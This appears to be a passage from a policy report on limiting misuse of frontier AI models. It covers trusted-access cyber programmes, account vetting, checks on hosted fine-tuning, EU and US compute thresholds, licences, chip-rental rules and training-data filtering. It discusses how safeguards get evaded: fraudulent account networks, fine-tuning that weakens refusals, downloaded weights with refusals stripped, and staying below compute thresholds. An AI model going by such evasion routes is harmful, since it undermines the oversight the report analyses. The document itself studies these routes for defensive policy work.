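The two companies' practices differed less than their statements suggest, and they have since become more alike. OpenAI used automated checks for its less permissive models but repeatedly released its most permissive ones first to a small selected group. Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations to Glasswing in June, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). It already ran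 a separate verification route for security professionals, which had one level of access and did not include Mythos. In October it merged this route and Glasswing into the three-tier programme, and applicants now have a published list of requirements. But existing Glasswing members moved into the highest tier without new approval for the models they already used, so organisations invited early still have an advantage.

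OpenAI's identity criteria are the easiest to automate, because software can compare a face with a passport. Deciding whether a redacted report shows competent and lawful testing takes judgement, which probably explains part of the difference between Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access and its two-week target for Red Team Access.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, define the access tiers and the conditions for entering each one. They argue that when developers assign tiers themselves, the process is fast but nobody outside the company verifies it. An outside body could also hear complaints from rejected applicants. However, the proposal is untested, and a public body would have to keep up with companies that changed their tiers several times in 2026.

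Developers use role rules in biology too. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a special-access programme that would give vetted life-sciences customers, including those working on biodefence, a less restricted version. Approval in one field does not always carry over to another. Anthropic's cyber programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so an approved security team at a vaccine company is still subject to the ordinary biology classifiers.

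### False identities, stolen accounts and insiders

If a developer approves 10,000 accounts for its permissive model and 0.5% of them are misrepresented or compromised, 50 such accounts have access to the model. The real number could be much lower or higher, since OpenAI's August announcement gives completion rates for each arrangement to a tenth of a percent but no failure rate for its vetting.

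The damage those 50 accounts could do depends partly on how quickly the developer finds them. If its monitoring flags 80% of the bad accounts and 1% of the honest ones, it will flag 40 bad accounts and about 100 honest ones. Staff can examine about 140 accounts by hand, which is an advantage of a vetted group over the general public. The monitoring would still miss ten bad accounts.

A photo ID and a selfie make it harder to apply under somebody else's name, but a person with a genuine passport and bad intentions can still pass. A company's registration number shows that the business exists, but not who controls it. Anthropic partly addressed this problem in September 2025 by extending its ban on customers in unsupported regions, including China, to companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by firms based in those regions. To enforce that rule, Anthropic has to trace ownership through subsidiaries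 and holding companies, and the owners may have good reason to hide it.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese AI developers had also evaded its regional restrictions. They had used networks of fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities, partly through services that resold access. The report shows that some organisations have the money and patience to open accounts in bulk, which would be harder in a programme that asks every applicant for a photo ID or a business registration. It came before Anthropic launched Glasswing and its verification route, so it isn't evidence that impostors have passed the current checks.

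Stealing an approved account may be easier than obtaining one. Since September, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for all individual Daybreak accounts. These physical devices hold a login credential that, according to SecurityBrief US, cannot be copied or extracted remotely as a password can. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* argues that such keys make a compromised account much harder and more expensive to create, validate and resell. The alliance promotes this kind of login, but its argument is sound for theft by remote attackers. The keys do less to stop an approved researcher who is a willing accomplice, who could lend someone the key or type in another person's requests. In the second case, only monitoring the requests would help.

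Anthropic also limits how long stolen credentials are useful. On its developer console, an API key (the code a program uses to connect to the model) used for Defense Access must expire within seven days. Anthropic will stop allowing these keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026, and it already requires customers in the two higher tiers to turn them off.

Resellers and contractors raise a different problem, because they may have honest reasons to use the model for people the developer has never vetted. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service an approved company offers its clients. In a managed service, the company's staff operate the model and review the results, and the client receives only the finished work. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model themselves.

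OpenAI has a similar arrangement with partners such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, which can build its cyber models into their products and services. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner, not the customer, has access to the underlying models. The partner and customer set the boundaries of each job together. OpenAI therefore depends on the partner to find out whether a customer has authority over the systems it wants tested.

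Insiders have already passed the checks, or work for an employer that has. Anthropic asks organisations in its two higher tiers to attest that they carry out background checks and that staff use devices the organisation controls. Limiting the number of users also reduces the risk of insider misuse. If each user had a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing the model, a team of 75 would have about a 7% chance of containing at least one person who misused it, compared with about 2.5% for a team of 25.

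### Who is left out

Independent researchers find and report many software flaws, but Anthropic admits individuals only to Defense Access. In the company's test, Opus 5.5 completed four of 50 runs in that tier, rather than 34. An independent researcher can be as skilled as an employee of a testing firm and still not qualify for any other tier. OpenAI's stated rules are more generous, since approved individuals can apply for both Daybreak tiers.

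The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers also complain that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Sol's 2% completion rate under Daybreak Blue lends some support to this complaint, at least for advanced work. The complaint is weaker for tasks that only the newest hosted models can do, because attackers using open-weight models cannot do them either.

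Small firms can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier, but they must pay for certificates, managed devices and background checks, and a new firm without an accreditation or a published find must wait until it has been registered for a year. Location also matters. Every partner Anthropic named at Glasswing's launch is headquartered in the United States, and a foreign bank seeking Specialized Access must pass a review in which the US government takes part. OpenAI is tightening its restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions, according to SecurityBrief US. Restricting a jurisdiction also excludes honest defenders who live there.

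The developers reply that access is widening and that most defenders don't need the highest tiers. OpenAI wants to include legitimate defenders "large and small", and is backing a $1 billion programme that subsidises access for government agencies and essential-service providers with limited resources. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it intended to include more organisations outside the United States. SiliconANGLE, citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access by June. Anthropic also says that people without approval can use its public models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. This is of limited help to a malware analyst, because Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on those models block most cyber work.

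People outside the programmes arguably also benefit from the work of those inside. Between April and July 2026, Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems. Anyone who relies on those systems benefits when the partners fix them, but a hospital that runs software written by its own staff still has to find the flaws in that software.

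## Fine-tuning on the developer's own servers

A trusted-access programme gives approved users a model that the developer has already trained and tested. Fine-tuning lets customers change the model, so the developer must decide what to permit before it knows how the new version will behave. On a hosted service, the developer still has a good deal of control because it runs the training and the customer never receives the weights.

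### The process and its checks

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes the usual steps. The customer writes a file of at least 10 example requests with good answers, though OpenAI suggests starting with 50. The customer uploads the file, chooses a base model and starts a job, which may take minutes or hours. OpenAI's software adjusts the weights on the company's servers and gives the customer an identifier for the new model. The customer uses this identifier in requests, just like the name of any other OpenAI model.

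Google's service is similar. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The customer can also choose an "adapter size". An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the service trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. In a common version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the change to a large table of weights is the product of two much thinner tables. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, two thin tables of width 16 hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the about 16.8 million in the full table. A larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and time.

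The checks come before and after the training run. Microsoft described both kinds in 2025 for the fine-tuning it offered on its Azure cloud. Its software screened the training data and could reject a file, telling the customer which types of harm it had found, such as violence or self-harm. After training, the software tested the new model for harmful answers in simulated conversations before the customer could deploy it. OpenAI also tests the finished model. It sets a pass threshold for each category of harm, blocks a model that misses any threshold, and tells the customer which categories the model failed.

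| Step | Check or condition | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a job | OpenAI accepts only organisations that have recently used a tuned model | Role rule |
| Uploading data | Microsoft's software rejects files with certain types of harmful content | Function rule about the data |
| Training | The run takes place on the developer's servers, and the weights stay there | Procedural condition |
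| Testing the result | OpenAI blocks models that give too many harmful answers | Function rule about the resulting behaviour |
| Using the model | The developer can monitor requests and suspend the account | Function rule, enforced against the account |

Most of these checks apply equally to every customer. None resembles the vetting in a cyber programme, where a testing firm must show accreditation or a client reference.

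### Which models customers can tune

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, organisations that tuned models in the past have been able to start a job only if they have used a tuned model within the previous 60 days. OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs altogether on 6 January 2027. The interim restrictions are role rules, but they depend on whether an organisation is a recent customer, which is little evidence of whether it is trustworthy.

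The service had already fallen behind OpenAI's best models. According to a customer's post in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, supervised fine-tuning was available only for variants of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed tuned versions of o4-mini and of the smallest GPT-4.1 model for shutdown on 23 October 2026. The other GPT-4.1 models and their tuned versions will shut down on 14 January 2027. A customer who tunes one of these models just before the January cutoff for training will have little more than a week to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer.

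OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the closure. Tessl, a company that makes tools for software developers, links it to newer models needing less fine-tuning, and notes that OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses in 2025. That is plausible, because a long prompt with good instructions can now do much of what a small training file used to do. Fear of misuse may have played a part, but the schedule doesn't suggest an emergency, since OpenAI gave existing customers eight months to keep training models and left the tuned models running.

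Google, by contrast, has been expanding its fine-tuning options. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* report that supervised fine-tuning became generally available in October for Gemini 3.5 Flash and two smaller "Flash-Lite" models, and in November for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google also offers preference tuning for some Gemini models. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains that the customer supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one, and the model becomes more likely to give answers of the preferred kind. Since September, Google Cloud has also offered a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning in its web console, where the customer writes a program, or sets up another model, to score the answers. However, Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, and the launch notes for the more capable Gemini 4 models don't include tuning among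 the many features they list.

Google at first restricted access to some fine-tuning on its servers. In June 2026 a customer posted an *Allowlist request* on Google's developer forum, asking the company to approve its project for tuning Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The customer gave its project ID, confirmed that billing was active and described its product, a real-time interview tool. Google made tuning of that model generally available four months later, so it probably restricted access more because the feature was unfinished than to prevent misuse.

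Anthropic's models have always been a small part of this market. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, listed one Claude model in July 2026, Claude 3 Haiku. Customers could tune this small 2024 model in a single US region. But AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* states that customers cannot start new tuning jobs on a model once it becomes "legacy", and Claude 3 Haiku became legacy in that region on 10 March and retired there on 10 September. CallSphere's *Anthropic Claude Fine-Tuning Patterns on Amazon Bedrock (2026)* (2026), an article on a software vendor's blog, says that Anthropic offers no fine-tuning through its own public interface. The article is a weak source because it still described the Bedrock route as open a week after AWS's rule had closed it to new jobs. If it is right about Anthropic's own interface, customers now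 have no public way to tune a Claude model.

| Developer | Models open to new tuning jobs in late 2026 | Methods | Who can start a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, until 6 January 2027 | Supervised | Recent users of tuned models |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 and 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.5 and 3.8 Flash | Supervised; preference and reinforcement for some Gemini models | Google Cloud customers |
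| Anthropic | Apparently none | None | Nobody |
| Amazon | Nova models, including Nova 2 Lite | Fine-tuning through Bedrock | AWS customers |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer the public a documented way to fine-tune their strongest models. Whatever the companies' reasons, this protects those models from retraining by strangers more reliably than any screening could. It also disadvantages customers with unusual needs that prompts cannot meet.

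### Services that tune open-weight models

Customers can still pay another company to fine-tune an open-weight model for them. In February 2026 Amazon extended reinforcement fine-tuning to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and to Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) promotes the service to developers without deep expertise or large sets of labelled data. A firm that has lost access to OpenAI's own service could train an OpenAI open-weight model on Amazon's servers with fairly small changes to its code. The following month Amazon added 12 models to SageMaker, its broader machine-learning service. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026), they include gpt-oss-120b and models from DeepSeek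 and Meta, and customers do not have to manage any hardware. Google also tunes open models, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* gives customers a choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights and can produce better results at a higher cost.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, runs a specialist fine-tuning service called Tinker. It became generally available in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available*, 2025).

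Tinker relies heavily on its contract with the customer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) requires customers to give accurate account information, follow an acceptable-use policy and take responsibility for the lawfulness of their training data. The company may monitor what customers do, by software or by hand, but does not have to. It may suspend an account immediately if it reasonably decides that the use poses a security risk, breaks the policy or could be fraudulent. These are mostly function rules, and they require much less of a customer than a trusted-access programme does.

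The biggest difference between Tinker and OpenAI's or Google's service is that Tinker's terms allow Thinking Machines Lab to let customers download the weights of certain open models, including the changes they have made. Suspending a customer's account does not affect a copy already downloaded. Thinking Machines Lab has also released weights of its own, and its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to modified versions as well as the originals, but the company could act on a breach only if it found out about one.

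Anyone with the skill and the chips can retrain an open-weight model without these services, so the services are responsible for only part of that risk. They do make retraining easier, since customers need much less skill and don't have to manage any hardware. They also give somebody a chance to check the data and the customer, which doesn't exist when people train models on their own machines.

### Commitments in safety frameworks

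Several developers have published safety frameworks, which are company policies on how to identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. The framework from the chipmaker Nvidia commits it to restricting at-will fine-tuning of frontier models, so that customers cannot retrain them as they please. Such a restriction could involve screening the training data, approving customers or allowing fine-tuning only on a short list of models. The commitment covers only services that Nvidia controls. Nvidia releases the weights of its Nemotron models, and people who download them can train them elsewhere.

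The value of such promises depends on their wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. The frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its promises.

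The wording has legal consequences in California, which can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A regulator would therefore find it difficult to enforce a promise to "restrict" tuning, but could check whether a developer had kept a promise to test every tuned model against a published threshold.

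### Why screening the examples is not enough

A data screen checks whether each training example is harmful, but the developer needs to know how the model will behave after learning from all of them together. Training changes weights that the model also uses for many other requests, so it can affect answers on subjects that never appeared in the training data.

A reviewer might find nothing to reject in a file of several thousand corrected laboratory protocols, but training on it could still give the model dangerous skills as a by-product, the kind of risk OpenAI's researchers warned of when they tested gpt-oss. Researchers have also found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training examples look harmless.

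Reinforcement fine-tuning makes screening even harder, because the uploaded file contains no model answers to check. Screening only the uploaded tasks will not reveal the behaviour that the scoring rewards. The developer would also have to examine the scoring program, whose effect may be hard to predict from its code.

Stricter screening causes more false alarms. If a screen wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless examples, independently of one another, a harmless file of 1,000 examples has about a 37% chance of passing without a flag. A service that rejected every flagged file would turn away most honest customers with files of that size. If it accepted files with a few flags, some harmful examples would get through too.

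Screening is still worth doing because it catches careless customers and openly abusive datasets before the developer uses any computing power on them. But the developer cannot rely on it to guarantee how the finished model will behave.

### Tests, monitoring and finished models

Testing the tuned model is a more direct check because it measures behaviour, but it covers only a sample of possible requests. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 requests of some type, a test with 500 of them has about a 61% chance of finding nothing. Tests for violent or sexual content are also weak evidence of whether training has made the model better at breaking into computers. Developers have more thorough tests for dangerous capabilities, but these require experts and time. A company can run them on a few new models a year, but probably not on every model its customers train.

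After the tests, the developer of a hosted service can monitor a tuned model's requests and answers just as it monitors those of the original. It can also switch the model off, since it holds the only copy. But businesses often build tuned models into products for their own customers, so thousands of people may send requests through one account. In November 2026 Google Cloud made a partial remedy generally available for Gemini. A business can attach an anonymous code for each user to its requests, which lets Google trace a violation to one person and may spare the whole project from suspension. This depends on the business assigning the codes honestly.

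A developer can avoid much of the uncertainty by training the specialist model itself and offering customers the finished version, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber. The developer chooses the data, tests one model thoroughly and then decides who may use it. Google Cloud offers "cyber" versions of three Gemini 4 models for defensive work, but only to customers approved under its Fairwind Program. It also offers several Claude models through Anthropic's verification programme, and customers do not need to retrain them. In these cases, a rule by role replaces a judgement about each customer's training data.

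Some specialist models don't need an approval requirement. In November Google removed the one for AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA, and any Google Cloud project can now deploy it.

Finished models suit fields where many customers want the same skills. They are of little use to a hospital that wants a model trained on its own clinical notes, or a manufacturer whose fault reports use a private code. Those customers can tune one of Google's Flash models under Google's supervision, or they can tune an open-weight model and download the weights, but then the training service can no longer monitor how the model is used.

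## Fine-tuning elsewhere: legal thresholds, licences and computing power

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can retrain them without the developer's knowledge. The remaining controls are laws that place duties on people who modify models, the licence attached to the weights, and checks by the companies that rent out chips. A developer can also try to keep dangerous skills out of the weights before releasing them.

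### Modified models under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which broadly means whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) points out that these duties can affect people who share models on Hugging Face. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

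Fine-tuning can create a new model under the Act, but the Act does not specify when the person doing it becomes a provider. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute, the total number of operations in training, as an indicator. The modifier normally counts as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute.

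If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute because the developer hasn't published it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it does not.

The Commission expects a modification on this scale to use a lot of new data and to change the risks in ways the original provider could not have foreseen. It chose a relative threshold because training a large model takes more computing power than training a small one on the same data. It concedes that few modifications may meet the test now, and describes the test as "primarily forward-looking".

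A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But if the model is one with systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act in July 2026 postponed many other duties but kept the original timetable for the general-purpose model rules. The figures may still change, since the Commission plans to review compute thresholds in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).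 Changing the 10²⁵ figure would also change the fallback for systemic-risk models.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* indicates that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, which are expected to continue.

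### How much fine-tuning the EU threshold covers

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weights.

Consider a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

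- Original training: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations
- One-third threshold: 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations
- Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations

The fine-tuning job takes 50,000 times less computing than the threshold, even though 100 million tokens is a large dataset, roughly 75 million words of English. The number of parameters cancels out because it is the same in both calculations, so a modifier who retrains all the weights crosses the threshold only by using a third as many tokens as the original developer, which here means 5 trillion. Under the fallback figure, the modifier would need about 1.4 trillion. Reinforcement learning takes more computing per task because the model also has to generate its attempts, but the increase is far less than 50,000 times.

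Even a well-funded attacker could stay below the threshold. When OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss, they assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. If an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $8 million would buy about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than half the one-third threshold for the 400-billion-parameter model, but above the fallback.

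The threshold can therefore cover a company that trains an open-weight model on trillions more tokens to make its own general model, but it cannot cover someone who uses a modest dataset to remove a model's refusals or add a specialist skill. Compute measures the amount of training, which is a poor guide to whether that training made the model more dangerous.

A second gap concerns people who never release the modified model. The Act applies to models placed on the EU market, including free downloads supplied in the course of business. A criminal who retrains a model and keeps it for his own attacks generally places nothing on the market, however much computing power he uses.

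*Beyond Training* (2026), citing Pistillo and Villalobos, points out that developers can also stay below compute thresholds by expanding an existing model or reusing parts of existing models. Enforcement mostly relies on what developers report. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing threshold rule comes with an independent technical means of checking the reported figures or finding undisclosed training runs.

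A separate EU rule is based on purpose instead of compute. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), someone who modifies an AI system so that it becomes "high-risk" may become its provider. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. This function rule could cover a small fine-tuning job that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants. It is much less useful against someone who trains a model to write malware, because that person would be unlikely to register it as a product. Most of the high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

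### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that SB 53 is a narrower successor to SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed.

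Both laws count the original training together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a company cannot stay below 10²⁶ operations by calling the last stage of its training "fine-tuning". A "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model. Someone who downloads a model that took 10²⁶ operations and adds 10²⁰ more has not done so, and therefore, on a natural reading of the text, has no duties under either law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the New York law also excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models.

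Frontier developers must publish a new transparency report when they release a "substantially modified" version of one of their own models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial, so each company largely sets its own test. Neither law treats sharing a model mainly for evaluation as a release, so a developer can give outside testers an unfinished version without first publishing a report.

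New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, but California has no such exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The difference probably matters little in practice. At the chip price and speed assumed above, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, more than almost any university could spend on one model. A university laboratory that fine-tunes someone else's model is below the threshold in either state.

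MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York also dropped the original RAISE Act's coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a more powerful one. In SB 53, California's legislators found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may in future pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

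### Open-weight licences

A licence can restrict a modification of any size. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models includes function rules, in a policy that forbids using the models to develop weapons or malicious code and forbids removing their safety measures. It also includes role rules. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta, and people and companies based in the European Union get no rights to the models that process images as well as text. Other developers impose far fewer restrictions. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits use and modification for any purpose.

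EU law gives developers some reason to choose a permissive licence. According to the Commission's FAQ, providers may be exempt from some documentation duties if their licence allows free access, use, modification and distribution. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for this exemption.

If a user breaks a licence, normally only the company that issued it can sue. A hospital whose systems go down in an attack has no claim under a contract between Meta and the attacker. Even if the developer finds and sues the person responsible, it may struggle to prove a financial loss, since it gave the model away.

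It is also unclear whether copyright covers model weights, because copyright usually protects human authorship and a computer calculates the weights during training. If copyright doesn't apply, the developer has to rely on contract, and someone who got the weights from a third party may never have accepted the terms. The developer can ask a model-sharing site to remove a copy, which makes the model harder to find but doesn't affect people who already have it.

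Studies of these sites suggest that many people ignore or lose track of the terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a project used a model, the project's licence dropped restrictions from the model's licence. Much of this may be carelessness, but the next user still sees a licence without the restrictions. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) identified 8,608 repositories of open-weight models modified to weaken their safeguards. Not all of these modifications breached a licence, since many licences allow them. But modified models are easy to obtain, so an attacker may not need to do any fine-tuning.

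Licences work best on companies that have a reputation and assets to protect, because the threat of losing the licence gives them a reason to comply that an anonymous attacker doesn't have. A bank's lawyers, for example, will read the terms before the bank builds a product on a model.

### Checks on customers who rent chips

Most people who want to retrain a large model have to rent the chips, and governments can require the company that owns them to check who the customer is.

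The US government has done this mainly through export controls, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In May 2025 BIS warned chip suppliers about data centres that train AI models for companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that BIS treated such training as a warning sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons use. For some chip exports, a January 2026 BIS rule required licence applicants to show that the recipient would screen its remote users, and to list remote users connected with China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

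In November 2026 BIS extended its controls to the rental of computing power abroad. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a group of embargoed countries that includes China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will give those companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

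The supplier must find out whether the data centre checks who owns its customers, and record the answer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping the chips. A data centre that later starts renting more than the threshold to covered companies needs its own authorisation, even if the chips were already installed. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

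The rule closes some obvious loopholes. BIS adds together the power of "linked" data centres that share work, so a provider cannot avoid the rule by splitting one large cluster between two buildings. Nor can a Chinese company avoid it by asking a foreign firm to do the training, because the rule also applies when someone uses remote access to train models for a covered company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

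This is a role rule, since it depends on where a customer or its parent is based. It has one exception by function, for systems that only recommend products or content. A court may have to decide whether BIS had the power to make the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had supported a bill to give it that authority. The bill has not become law.

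The threshold affects large training runs much more than fine-tuning. The table below shows how long different jobs would take on 750 H100 chips, again at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. The first four rows are for the 400-billion-parameter model.

| Job | Operations | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 13 minutes |
| Modification at the EU's fallback threshold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 4 months |
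| Modification at the EU's one-third threshold | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | About 15 months |
| Original training | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Almost 4 years |
| Training at the California and New York threshold | 10²⁶ | More than 10 years |

A company needs many times more than 750 chips to train a new frontier model within a few months, so it will probably need a data centre with a licence. Fine-tuning an existing model could take less than two hours on 100 chips. According to WilmerHale, BIS counts all the access that covered companies receive at a data centre, so a small job could still fall under the rule if the data centre's total is high enough, though the customer could take the job to a smaller provider.

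BIS could lower the threshold, but suppliers and data centres would then have to investigate far more customers, most of them doing ordinary work. The checks would also reveal little about misuse, because they concern only a customer's ownership. They would not cover a criminal group with a front company in Canada. Smaller models make the problem worse, since people can fine-tune many of them on a few chips of their own.

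The same rule formally abolished a US control on exporting the weights of advanced models. The Biden administration had introduced that control in January 2025, but the government never enforced it.

### Keeping dangerous skills out of released weights

These limits have led some developers to change what their models learn. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters, and it published the weights the following month. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking material and vulnerability-research tasks from the text used in a middle stage of training and from the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept the general programming material.

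Moonshot then compared the result with a similar model trained without these measures. On a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0% and the other model 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model failed about twice as often, but it still did much better than Moonshot's previous model, which scored 33% according to The Next Web. Removing the material reduced the improvement in hacking skill but did not prevent it, probably because finding flaws in code depends heavily on understanding code.

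Filtering may work better where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, while safeguards added after training were much easier to undo. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so the method offers less protection against an attacker who already has the right documents.

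Filtering has the advantage that the developer doesn't need to identify anyone. But it makes the skill unavailable to everyone, including a security team that wants to test its own network. Its effectiveness also depends on how well the developer predicts what will be dangerous, because the developer cannot correct a mistake in weights that other people have already copied.

### Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers

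Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security because they let more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The Hugging Face investigation in July supports part of this argument, since the responders had to resort to an open-weight model. Open weights also help people left out of trusted-access programmes.

The basic argument against release is that the developer loses control of downloaded copies. An attacker can remove the model's refusals and use it without anyone logging the activity. This matters more as models become able to carry out longer attacks with less human help.

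Much of the disagreement is about how attackers and defenders can use the same skill. Defenders have the source code of their own systems and can search for flaws before an attacker does. But they must also fix what they find, and a hospital with old equipment may take months to install a patch, or have no patch to install. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. A model that finds flaws quickly will therefore help organisations that can also repair them quickly, and may leave the others worse off.

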